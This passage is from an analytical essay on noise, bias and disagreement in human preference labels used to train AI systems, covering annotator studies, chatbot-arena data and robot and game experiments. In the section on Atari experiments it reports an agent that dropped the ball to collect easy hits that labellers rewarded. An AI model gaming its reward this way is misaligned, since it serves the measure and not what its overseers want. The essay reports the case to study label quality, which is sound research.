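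One lottery offered a 25 percent chance of €84 and another a 55 percent chance of €36. On average, people valued the first at €20.93 and the second at €17.48. But when they gave the chance of winning €120 that would be as good as each lottery, the average was 18 percent for the first and 25 percent for the second. By their median answers, 148 people valued the first lottery more in euros but the second more in chances of €120. Nobody did the opposite, although random errors should produce contradictions in both directions. On most pairs of lotteries, over 60 percent of people gave answers that no single ranking could fit. Loomes and colleagues conclude that errors around a transitive preference cannot explain this.

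Within each set of three lotteries, the majority choices formed a ranking, so their result does not show that direct choices cycle. The contradictions appear when choices are combined with valuations. This matters for developers who train on both comparisons and ratings, because a judge could sincerely prefer one answer in a comparison and give the other a higher rating.

### Three consistent judges, one cycle

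A dataset can contain a cycle even if each judge's preferences are transitive. Suppose three judges rank three chatbot answers from best to worst. The first cares most about accuracy and ranks them ABC, the second cares about brevity and ranks them BCA, and the third cares about tone and ranks them CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox, after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same three rankings to illustrate it.

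The arithmetic is the same as for the adviser with three classrooms, except that each ranking now belongs to a different person. None of the judges has made an error, since every label matches the judge's own considered preference. But a developer who treats the majority as correct would count each judge as wrong on one pair, or three of the nine labels in total. "Correcting" those labels would replace the judges' three consistent rankings with the same cycle for all of them.

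Random flips cannot do this to a single ranking if there are enough labels, because flip rates below one half leave the majority on every pair unchanged. With only one label per pair and a flip rate of ε, a cycle can appear by accident, with probability

(1 − ε)²ε + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε)

If each label is flipped independently 20 percent of the time, three items with a consistent true ranking will appear to form a cycle 16 percent of the time. Taking the majority of 11 labels on each pair lowers this to about 1 percent. A cycle that remains as labels accumulate must have another cause, such as disagreement between judges, a real cycle in one judge's preferences, or errors that reverse some pairs but not others.

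Some directional errors create no cycles. If a judge adds the same bonus for length in every comparison, the bonus becomes part of each answer's score, and the biased choices fit a ranking perfectly. Xing makes the same point about a preference for familiar formats. The absence of cycles is therefore not evidence that labels are unbiased.

If three judges ranked three answers at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle one time in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when at least three judges rank at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. But judges who rank at random share no idea of what makes an answer good. Most annotators agree that a wrong or incoherent answer is worse than a correct one, and any such agreement makes cycles rarer.

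### Cycles in comparisons of AI outputs

Papers on training language models often state that human preferences are cyclic. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles as one way people violate the Bradley-Terry model. Direct evidence from human judgements of AI outputs is less clear.

In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), professional designers compared images from four generators, two at a time. Five designers judged each of 80 prompts on each of nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony. The released data are suspiciously consistent, with no cycles within any designer's choices. If the designers had erred independently on just 1 percent of choices, about 140 of the 14,400 sets of three images would contain a cycle. But the designers compared all the images for a prompt in one sitting and continued until they had settled on a ranking, so they could easily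 keep their choices consistent, unlike annotators who see each pair separately.

Pooling the designers' rankings produced some majority cycles, but for each of the nine criteria, cycles appeared in no more than 21 percent of prompts, the rate expected from random rankings.

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, provides much more data. Xing examined 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The log-odds failed the zero-total condition by more than chance would explain, at the 1 percent significance level, so no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these votes exactly. Xing attributes this to voters noticing the difference between some models more easily than between others. Random flips or pooling votes from different people and prompts would also break the condition. The result is therefore evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, but not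 evidence of majority cycles.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a majority cycle in Arena data among three early open models: RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy. A large table of win rates will contain a few cycles by chance, especially among models of similar quality. One model in the table beat every other, so the cycle did not affect which model ranked first.

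*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), the largest of these studies, used 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores predict. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. The moderate utility model predicts this pattern because similar options are easier to compare, and the pattern does not require cycles.

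AI judges also produce cycles. *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 10.8 percent for Llama-3-8B, a small, older model. A judge with a fixed ranking that erred at random on 12 percent of pairs would produce cycles in about the same share of triples, so the rate alone does not show that the model's underlying preferences are intransitive. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' choices as the result of a mixture of several orderings, much as Regenwetter and colleagues explain the cycles Tversky reported.

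### Learning without a single score

A model can represent cycles if it scores pairs of answers instead of single answers. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), gives each answer a list of numbers and calculates from two such lists how strongly one answer beats the other. In a simple version, each answer is a point (x, y), and the score of the first answer over the second is

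x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

Swapping the answers reverses the sign. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.87. The logistic formula converts that margin into a 70 percent chance of winning for the favored answer in each pair.

Training then needs a new target, because there is no score to maximise. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the preferences as a two-player game in which each player submits an answer and the one the judges prefer wins. The aim is to find a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. With the three rotated judges, this strategy is to give each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats all the others, the strategy is to always give that answer.

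Random flips do not change the solution of this game, because they shrink every answer's margin over 50 percent by the same proportion. Directional errors can change which answer wins a comparison, so this approach is as vulnerable to them as an ordinary reward model is.

Evidence that such methods help with human preferences is limited. The General Preference Model was tested for its ability to learn cycles on a dataset built from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had rated on several criteria. The dataset contains sets of three answers where, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. Each cycle exists only because the criterion changes between comparisons, and no person made cyclic choices. The test shows that the model can represent cycles, but not that human labels contain many.

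*Similar Models, Broken Odds* tested a smaller change on human votes that keeps one score per model and adds four to six parameters for ties and for how closely two models are related. On held-out votes, plain scores left the odds between related models about 9 percent too close to even, and the correction roughly halved this error. Most of the improvement in predicting votes came from handling ties, and the leaderboard order barely changed. When the study applied the correction unchanged to newly released models, the gains in the accuracy of head-to-head odds were too small to establish.

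Even if a cycle comes from disagreement, a model that represents the cycle does not show who disagrees. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot identify the mix of annotator types. Suppose half of the judges rank three answers ABC and the other half rank them CBA. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them BAC and the other half CAB. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because B is always in the middle in the first and A is in the second. Recording who gave each label would also work if the same people judged all three pairs.

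## What annotation records and studies of annotators show

Economists study errors by asking the same person the same question more than once, but preference datasets rarely contain such repeats. Most report how often different annotators agree, and that rate reflects both individual mistakes and real differences between people.

### Agreement with others and with oneself

Agreement about chatbot answers is often modest. The HH-RLHF researchers agreed with their annotators on about 63 percent of pairs. Wu showed pairs from the same dataset to 50 online workers, whose choices matched the recorded labels only 56 percent of the time. *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, reports almost 80 percent agreement among its human annotators and compares this with a range of 60 to 75 percent. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2,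 where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Agreement rates depend heavily on how ties are treated. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas written by AI systems. Two people gave the same verdict on 44 percent of comparisons but picked opposite sides on only 10 percent. In the rest, one called a tie and the other did not.

The closest counterpart to a lottery experiment is a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal details. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again and favoured the same answer 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent where they had originally called one answer much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly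 better, though with so few pairs this gap could be chance. The scale allowed ties, so some of the other 32 percent may have been ties the second time instead of reversals. Even so, people judging answers to their own questions were about as inconsistent as people choosing between hard lottery pairs.

The study's reward model predicted people's clear preferences with 73 percent accuracy, almost as often as people repeated them. Higher accuracy may still have been possible. If someone errs independently on 15 percent of answers, two of their answers to the same question match about 74 percent of the time, but a model that always predicted their real preference would match 85 percent of their answers.

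*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, includes an even smaller retest. One annotator judged one of their own conversations again weeks later and made the same pairwise choices 60 percent of the time. The same annotator predicted other people's choices with 64 percent accuracy.

Other judgements of AI outputs are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, even with the answers in reverse order. Yet different annotators agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, but people can evidently hold fairly steady views that differ from their colleagues'.

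### Why agreement does not give an error rate

The 63 percent agreement on HH-RLHF is compatible with very different error rates:

| Explanation | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| The researchers are always right | 37% |
| Researchers and annotators slip independently at the same rate | 25% |
| Both are wrong on the same 10% of pairs and slip independently on the rest | 36% |
| Nobody errs, but on every pair about a quarter of people sincerely prefer the less popular answer | 0% |

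Wu takes the 63 percent agreement rate to imply 10 to 15 percent noise. If annotators made independent slips at that rate, they would agree about 75 to 82 percent of the time, so much of the remaining disagreement would have to come from differences in taste.

Retesting annotators on the same pairs would narrow the range of estimates for how much of their disagreement comes from slips. Suppose that slips are equally common on every pair and that people agree with one another 63 percent of the time. If they agree with their own earlier answers 68 percent of the time, two people's underlying preferences must match on 86 percent of pairs, and most of the disagreement comes from slips. If they agree with themselves 90 percent of the time, their preferences match on only 66 percent of pairs, and most of the disagreement comes from differing preferences.

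### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research to argue that many annotations do not record preferences. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers. Researchers call these non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from genuine preferences, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, and from measurement artifacts, such as answers to a misread task.

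The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets with 100-point scales. PRISM participants rated chatbot answers, and PluriHarms annotators rated how harmful it would be to fulfil a user's request. Software picked out pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and the researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

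Neither percentage is an error rate. In PRISM, 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved different answers, which a person can reasonably score differently. The other 65 involved identical answers, and in 44 of those pairs both answers came from the same model. The PRISM percentage also depends on which pairs one counts. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent.

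The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. In four of the pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. According to the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies (44%) were ratings of these four pairs that differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected.

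The remaining three pairs made the same request in different words, so they are a better test:

| Request | Average rating, wording A | Average rating, wording B | People whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

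Large rating differences were about equally common for the app and the reactor. For the app, they nearly cancelled out, so more annotators would make the average more reliable. For the reactor, they mostly favoured wording A, which mentioned ignoring alarms. One person rated it 100 and wording B zero. Wording A scored 15 points higher on average, and adding annotators would not remove that gap.

Ghafouri and colleagues also read the 44 PRISM cases in which a participant gave different scores to the same answer from the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion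 and evasive on the other.

These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification also follows partly from their coding rules. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content of this kind as non-attitudes.

### Do inconsistent annotators lean one way?

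Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings. They treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of inconsistency, because the annotator's ratings then vary as much within a theme as across themes. Most annotators scored below 1, meaning that their ratings varied less within a theme than across themes.

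Less consistent annotators judged the prompts less harmful (r = −0.65), and the less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average. With 50 points as the cutoff for "harmful", filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements.

But the ratio does not measure whether an annotator rates the same prompt the same way twice. One annotator might give 90 to every prompt about self-harm, including questions about prevention, while another gives 90 to requests for methods and 10 to questions about prevention. The second annotator draws a sensible distinction, but their ratings vary more within the theme and average lower. The correlation may therefore partly reflect a difference between people who condemn whole topics and people who judge each request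 separately. Removing annotators who give lower ratings will also push some prompts over the cutoff, whatever their reasons for rating lower.

The result may not carry over to preference labels either. An annotator who rates everything 13 points lower still ranks any two items in the same order, so differences in general leniency don't affect pairwise choices. Direct comparisons can also reveal preferences that ratings miss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that annotators consistently preferred one answer on 45.5 percent of pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal. The ratings in *PluriHarms* (2026) are further removed from chatbot training because, as the paper acknowledges, its US-based annotators judged prompts, not responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

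### Defending a choice one did not make

An experiment by Wu suggests that the reasons annotators give for their choices can be unreliable too, so asking for reasons may not separate preferences from guesses. The experiment adapts choice blindness, a method from psychology in which an experimenter secretly swaps what a person has chosen and checks whether they notice.

Each of the 50 online workers judged 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and justified ten of their choices with the chosen answer on screen. In four of those ten cases, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their selection. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs.

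In one pair, the answers addressed why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the one that explained the connection with Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In 21 percent of swaps, the justification drew on the substituted answer, as it did here. In 34.5 percent it drew on the answer the participant had originally chosen, and in 35.5 percent it was too vague to match either. Language models classified most of the justifications, and Wu suggests that people should check more of these classifications.

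The experiment shows that people will defend choices they did not make, but not that their original choices were wrong. Participants chose with both answers in view, and many still remembered their reasons after the swap. A person can choose well and then fail to recognise the text, particularly when the page shows only one of the answers. Some participants may have noticed the swaps and said nothing, since 40 percent showed some awareness of them. The experiment did not include a retest, which would have shown whether the choices were stable.

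The result does undermine the use of a written justification as proof that a label is sound. Having annotators review anonymous explanations later, as in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, is probably a better check because it does not tell them which position to defend. In that study, agreement rose from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50 once annotators withdrew labels they no longer accepted, and to 0.69 after their fellow annotators' verdicts. Part of the original disagreement was therefore error, but some of it remained after both reviews.

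### Disagreements with a cause

Disagreement that survives review may be legitimate. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation", because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all be right. Zhang and colleagues, who traced most disagreement over chatbot answers to taste or vague requests, coded 50 divided pairs from each of two datasets. A pair could have several causes. These were the main ones:

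| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

With 50 pairs per dataset, a share could easily be off by ten percentage points. The coders also agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas just below 0.6. Still, careless mistakes would not explain why the same few features repeatedly divide annotators. On 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other. People rarely choose the wrong answer by accident when one seems clearly better to them, so most of these conflicts probably reflect different tastes or different readings of the request.

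Annotators also seem to disagree more when the choice is difficult. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read answers before choosing. Disagreement was more common among annotators who went back and forth between the answers at least twice, which suggests they found the choice hard, but rereading was more common among annotators who agreed.

### Errors that favour a feature

People differ in how much detail they want, but on average they choose longer answers. AlpacaFarm's annotators did so 62 percent of the time. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares AI systems' spoken conversations, measured a length bias of 12.9 percent in human judges and 17.3 percent in AI judges. Neither result shows how many of these choices were errors, because a longer answer may also be better.

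*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs generated to differ in quality, and people chose the better one 66.9 percent of the time. But the better output was also longer in 99.3 percent of comparisons, so these choices could reflect attention to quality, length or both. Annotators later returned to compare the excellent output with a new, longer one. The researchers warn that even this design cannot isolate a length bias, because the added text may contain useful analysis and rewriting can change the quality in other ways.

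*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) provides more direct evidence on confidence, using generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgements of which answers contained errors. Whether an answer is factually wrong is not a matter of taste, so this looks like a real error in a consistent direction. However, asking a model to sound more assertive may also change what it says, so the effect may not come from assertiveness alone.

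Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists other biases in preference data. Annotators may give too much weight to an answer's opening, its formatting, or its flattery and agreement with the user's views. Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than a bias toward flattery.

Position seems to matter much less to human judges:

- HelpSteer2-Preference found a gap of 5.1 percent between preferences for the two positions. Stronger models may have written more of the answers in the favoured position, so even this small gap may not be a bias.
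- *MTalk-Bench* measured a bias of 1.76 percent, which it calls minimal.
- *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no significant preference for either position (p = 0.59).
- *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, repeated 10 percent of its comparisons with the answers swapped. The human verdict stayed the same over 90 percent of the time on average.

Errors can also cluster by person. In a comparison of two older chatbots, *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020) found 54 cases in which annotators chose a reply that the researchers considered clearly worse, and all 54 came from seven annotators. Random flips would have spread the errors across everyone. The weaker chatbot had come out ahead by 2 percent, a result the researchers rejected after finding these cases. Removing a few careless workers will not always solve the problem, though. Ghafouri and colleagues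 found that consistency varied continuously across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones, and that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted how consistent a person would be.

### Wording, scales and beliefs

The way a developer asks the question can change the label. Wording affected ratings with the reactor prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues looked for more such effects in a small survey of 15 participants. Two pairs of equivalently worded prompts produced an average shift of 17.7 points, but only one of the shifts was statistically significant. Wu cites work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in which simple changes to wording or display shifted annotators' preferences.

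Rating scales matter because many pairs have no clear winner. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that had no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one answer. The developers then reduced each rating to a single winner for training. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could declare a tie and did so in 18 percent of the judgements that passed quality checks. If they had been forced to choose and had picked at random, 9 percent of all labels would have reversed on a retest because of those pairs alone. These errors are random in direction, but they occur only on pairs that people consider equal.

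Annotators' beliefs about an AI system can also affect their labels. Suppose two people compare the same two clips, one of a car taking a short road beside a cliff and the other of it taking a longer road away from the cliff. Someone who expects the trained car to drive well should prefer the short road, while someone who expects it to drive badly should prefer the longer one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a choice model in which people judge an action by what would follow if the agent they imagine were in control.

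One study split 259 online participants into three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, quickly in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, so if there were no ties, a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the safe-drive group about 65 percent of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary labels is uncertain.

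Whether these labels are errors depends on how well the trained car will drive, since a preference for caution makes sense for a car that drives badly but needlessly restricts one that drives well. A developer who showed every annotator the same misleading demonstration would bias all their labels in the same direction. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about an agent's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour during training.

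### Could a richer noise model absorb all this?

Defenders of current methods can reply that this evidence doesn't require abandoning noise models, since a reward model can include an error rate or a length preference for each annotator, or a difficulty for each pair. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* fits such a model to language labels and separates the difficulty of an item from lasting differences between annotators.

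Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such extensions exist but do not think they replace the distinction between types of response. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, because these contain no information about a person's values. A constructed preference contains some information that depends on the wording, so they would change how the question is asked. They would fix the task for a measurement artifact and keep both views for a genuine disagreement. They argue that adding parameters to one noise distribution loses these differences, and that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean towards permissive judgements.

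The reply is right about some of the evidence. If each annotator judges many pairs, a model can learn that one of them is careless or likes brief answers more than the others do. It could also treat a non-attitude as a coin toss. General leniency, the paper's main example of a directional bias, cancels out in pairwise choices without any extra parameters. The reply fails where every annotator shares a bias, such as trusting a confident tone, because parameters for individual differences can't detect it.

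Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items. In their example, a 5 percent repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to expose someone who answers at random but too few to measure most annotators' consistency precisely. If an annotator reverses 4 of 20 repeated choices, their true reversal rate could plausibly be from 8 to 42 percent.

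## Training on human labels and on synthetic labels

Giving an annotator the same items again shows how often their answers change, but not how much this harms a trained system. A more direct test is to train the same learner once on labels from people and once on labels from a scripted teacher. The scripted teacher needs a reward function, so most of these experiments use video games and simulated robots.

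### Human labels in games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues made this comparison in 2017, with 5,500 human labels for each of seven Atari games and 700 for each simulated robot. In most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse. The 5,500 human labels often did as well as about 3,300 synthetic ones, or 40 percent fewer. For the robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient.

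A random flip rate of about 11 percent could explain a 40 percent loss. The error bound for robust DPO implies that n labels with flip rate ε are worth (1 − 2ε)²n unflipped labels, or about 0.6n when ε is 0.113. This typical loss alone would make random flips look like a good model of the contractors.

Human labels did better than synthetic ones in the racing game Enduro and for a four-legged robot called Ant. No rate of random flips can explain this, because flips only remove information from perfect labels. In Enduro, an agent that is still exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but the contractors rewarded any progress toward overtaking. Human labels did better for Ant apparently because the instructions asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

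In the puzzle game Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing. But they ran each human-label experiment only once, while the synthetic results average three or five runs, so bad luck could also explain the failure.

Part of the human shortfall may come from the timing of labels rather than from wrong labels. A scripted teacher answers immediately and without breaks, but contractors worked at uneven times, so their labels could cluster on whatever the agent was doing then. On one robot task, progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

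### Mistakes or different goals?

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a follow-up experiment to try to separate human mistakes from differences in what people wanted. They trained agents on nine games, starting from an expert's recorded play and then adding up to 6,800 labels. Contractors' labels and a scripted teacher's labels gave similar results in most games. The contractors' labels gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better results only in Beamrider.

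The contractors' mistake rate was between 5 and 10 percent, so Ibarz and colleagues retrained the agents with a scripted teacher that erred at random at these rates. The mistakes had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. That game rarely awards points, so most pairs of clips are ties and few labels carry any information, which may explain why mistakes matter more there.

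Random mistakes alone don't explain the result on Pong. By the formula above, 6,800 labels with 10 percent flipped at random are worth about 4,350 clean ones. The agent could master Pong with very few synthetic labels, and the smallest set had 1,133. The human labels should therefore have been more than enough, but the agent trained on them did clearly worse.

The contractors seem to have valued things other than points. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. They also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This was meant to encourage exploration, but it trapped agents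 in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

Other human errors did much less damage. In Q*bert, the reward model trained on human labels missed small differences between short clips, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two. Its scores still matched the game's scores well over longer stretches of play, and the pattern was similar in Hero. Errors on close pairs can average out over a long game, but a preference for hitting the ball keeps pushing the agent in the same direction.

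The researchers' reward model already assumed a 5 percent flip rate, which is roughly the right error rate, but this did not help with Pong. If the measured mistakes include choices like marking down deaths, the contractors' rate of accidental errors was lower than 5 to 10 percent.

Slow feedback again put the human labels at a disadvantage. Contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, or about once every 12 rounds of training, while the scripted teacher responded after every round. Different goals are a convincing explanation for the difference in results where the researchers could identify the behaviour that people were rewarding, as in Pong. Smaller differences could come from the delay.

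### Ten labels per task

A more recent comparison gives a much smaller average gap. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) start with only ten labelled pairs of clips. Their method, VOTP, uses a model trained on videos of everyday human activity to find similar clips, then copies the preferences to thousands of unlabelled pairs. The robot then learns only from recorded behaviour.

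The table gives scores for walking and hopping robots, where 100 is roughly expert level, and success rates in percent for a robot arm. The last column shows results for the same learning algorithm when every reward was zero, so it received no information about the task.

| Task | Scripted labels | Human labels | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half expert data | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker, data from partial training | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
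| Walker, half expert data | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The two walker tasks account for the whole three-point difference between the averages. On the other five, human labels did slightly better, 75.6 against 75.2. Using human labels lowered the score by 17 points on one task and made it almost no worse on most of the others.

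On the walker task with expert data, training on human labels scored lower than training with no reward information. A robot that learns only from recordings tends to copy them, and half of these came from an expert, so it can walk well without a reward. Using the true reward raised the score only from 100.7, the result without reward information, to 109.9. Tasks like this can make a labelling method look successful when the labels contribute little, so a comparison of human and scripted labels should include a zero-reward run.

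The average also leaves out the task most favourable to human labels. On a second hopper dataset, recorded during partial training, even large numbers of scripted labels were ineffective for the methods that Luu and colleagues compared, so they used human labels instead. With those, VOTP scored 91.1, slightly above the 87.5 reached with the true reward.

With ten labels, one unusual choice makes up a tenth of the data, and VOTP then spreads that choice's influence to many other pairs. Four people without a robotics background labelled the arm tasks, and the labels for the walking and hopping robots came from an earlier project. Luu and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, but this does not show how the results would change with different labellers.

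### When most labels contradict the reward

Human labels can contradict a reward function more often than coin tosses would. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines human labels for Adroit, a simulated robotic hand that has to turn a pen to a target position. The labels contradicted the reward on 60 percent of pairs in a dataset of human demonstrations, and on 55 percent in a dataset from a program trained to imitate people. Yang and colleagues call these labels exceptionally noisy and argue that the noise limits what their method can learn.

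Random error cannot explain an expected rate above one half. Suppose labellers follow a standard of their own that agrees with the reward on a share a of pairs, and that they slip at rate e. They contradict the reward when they slip on a pair where the two standards agree, or answer correctly on a pair where they differ:

contradiction rate = ae + (1 − a)(1 − e) = ½ + ½(1 − 2a)(1 − 2e)

If labelers judge by the reward itself, a is 1 and the contradiction rate is e, which reaches 50 percent when they guess on every pair. As long as e is below one half, the contradiction rate can exceed 50 percent only if a is below one half, meaning that the labelers' standard disagrees with the reward on most pairs. For example, if the slip rate e is 10 percent and the contradiction rate is 60 percent, the two standards agree on only 37.5 percent of pairs.

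Chance could still make more than half the labels in a small sample contradict the reward. If people guessed on 100 pairs, at least 60 labels would contradict the reward about 3 percent of the time, and at least 55 would do so about 18 percent of the time, so the 55 percent figure would not be unusual in a sample of that size. Data-handling errors could also explain the result. Someone may have stored the winner and loser in the wrong order, or counted a choice as a contradiction when both clips earned the same reward. Such ties may be common, since this task seldom gives any reward.

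The training results suggest that the labels are more than noise. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two pen datasets, and DPPO, a 2023 method that trains a robot directly on preferences without a reward model, scored 76.3 and 75.1. When Yang and colleagues randomly flipped labels for a simulated four-legged robot, all the preference-based methods performed worse as the flip rate approached 50 percent. If 60 percent of the pen labels had picked the worse behaviour, a method trained on them should have done badly.

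Perhaps people judged the clips by something that the reward doesn't measure but that still leads to success, such as whether the hand gripped the pen securely. The labels may also have hardly mattered. Yang and colleagues' settings for the pen tasks include an extra term that encourages the robot to copy recorded actions, so it could have learned mainly from the demonstrations. Retraining with random labels in place of the human ones would distinguish these explanations, since unchanged scores would mean that the human labels had contributed nothing.

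Which explanation is right matters for any method that corrects for a flip rate. With ε set to 0.6, robust DPO's loss becomes

3 L(reversed) − 2 L(recorded)

This trains the model toward the opposite of what people chose. It is the right correction if the labels were stored backwards, but if people had good reasons for their choices, it would systematically undo those choices.

### Do the same methods win?

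Even if their errors are unrealistic, scripted labels could still help researchers choose a training method, as AlpacaFarm's simulated labels did for language models. The evidence from robotics is less direct.

Yang and colleagues' experiments seem at first to show that LiRE does better with scripted labels and DPPO with human ones. LiRE, which arranges clips into ranked lists before fitting a reward model, did better than DPPO in three of four groups of tasks with scripted labels. With human labels on the pen tasks, DPPO scored over 75 on both datasets, while LiRE scored 4.5 and 14.4.

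But the task and the source of the labels both changed. Yang and colleagues attribute LiRE's failure to its reliance on clips that appear in several comparisons. They also took DPPO's pen scores from the original paper instead of rerunning the method. On a third task with human labels, in which a robot arm presses a button, LiRE again did better than DPPO. The reversal therefore probably reflects the pen datasets more than human judgement.

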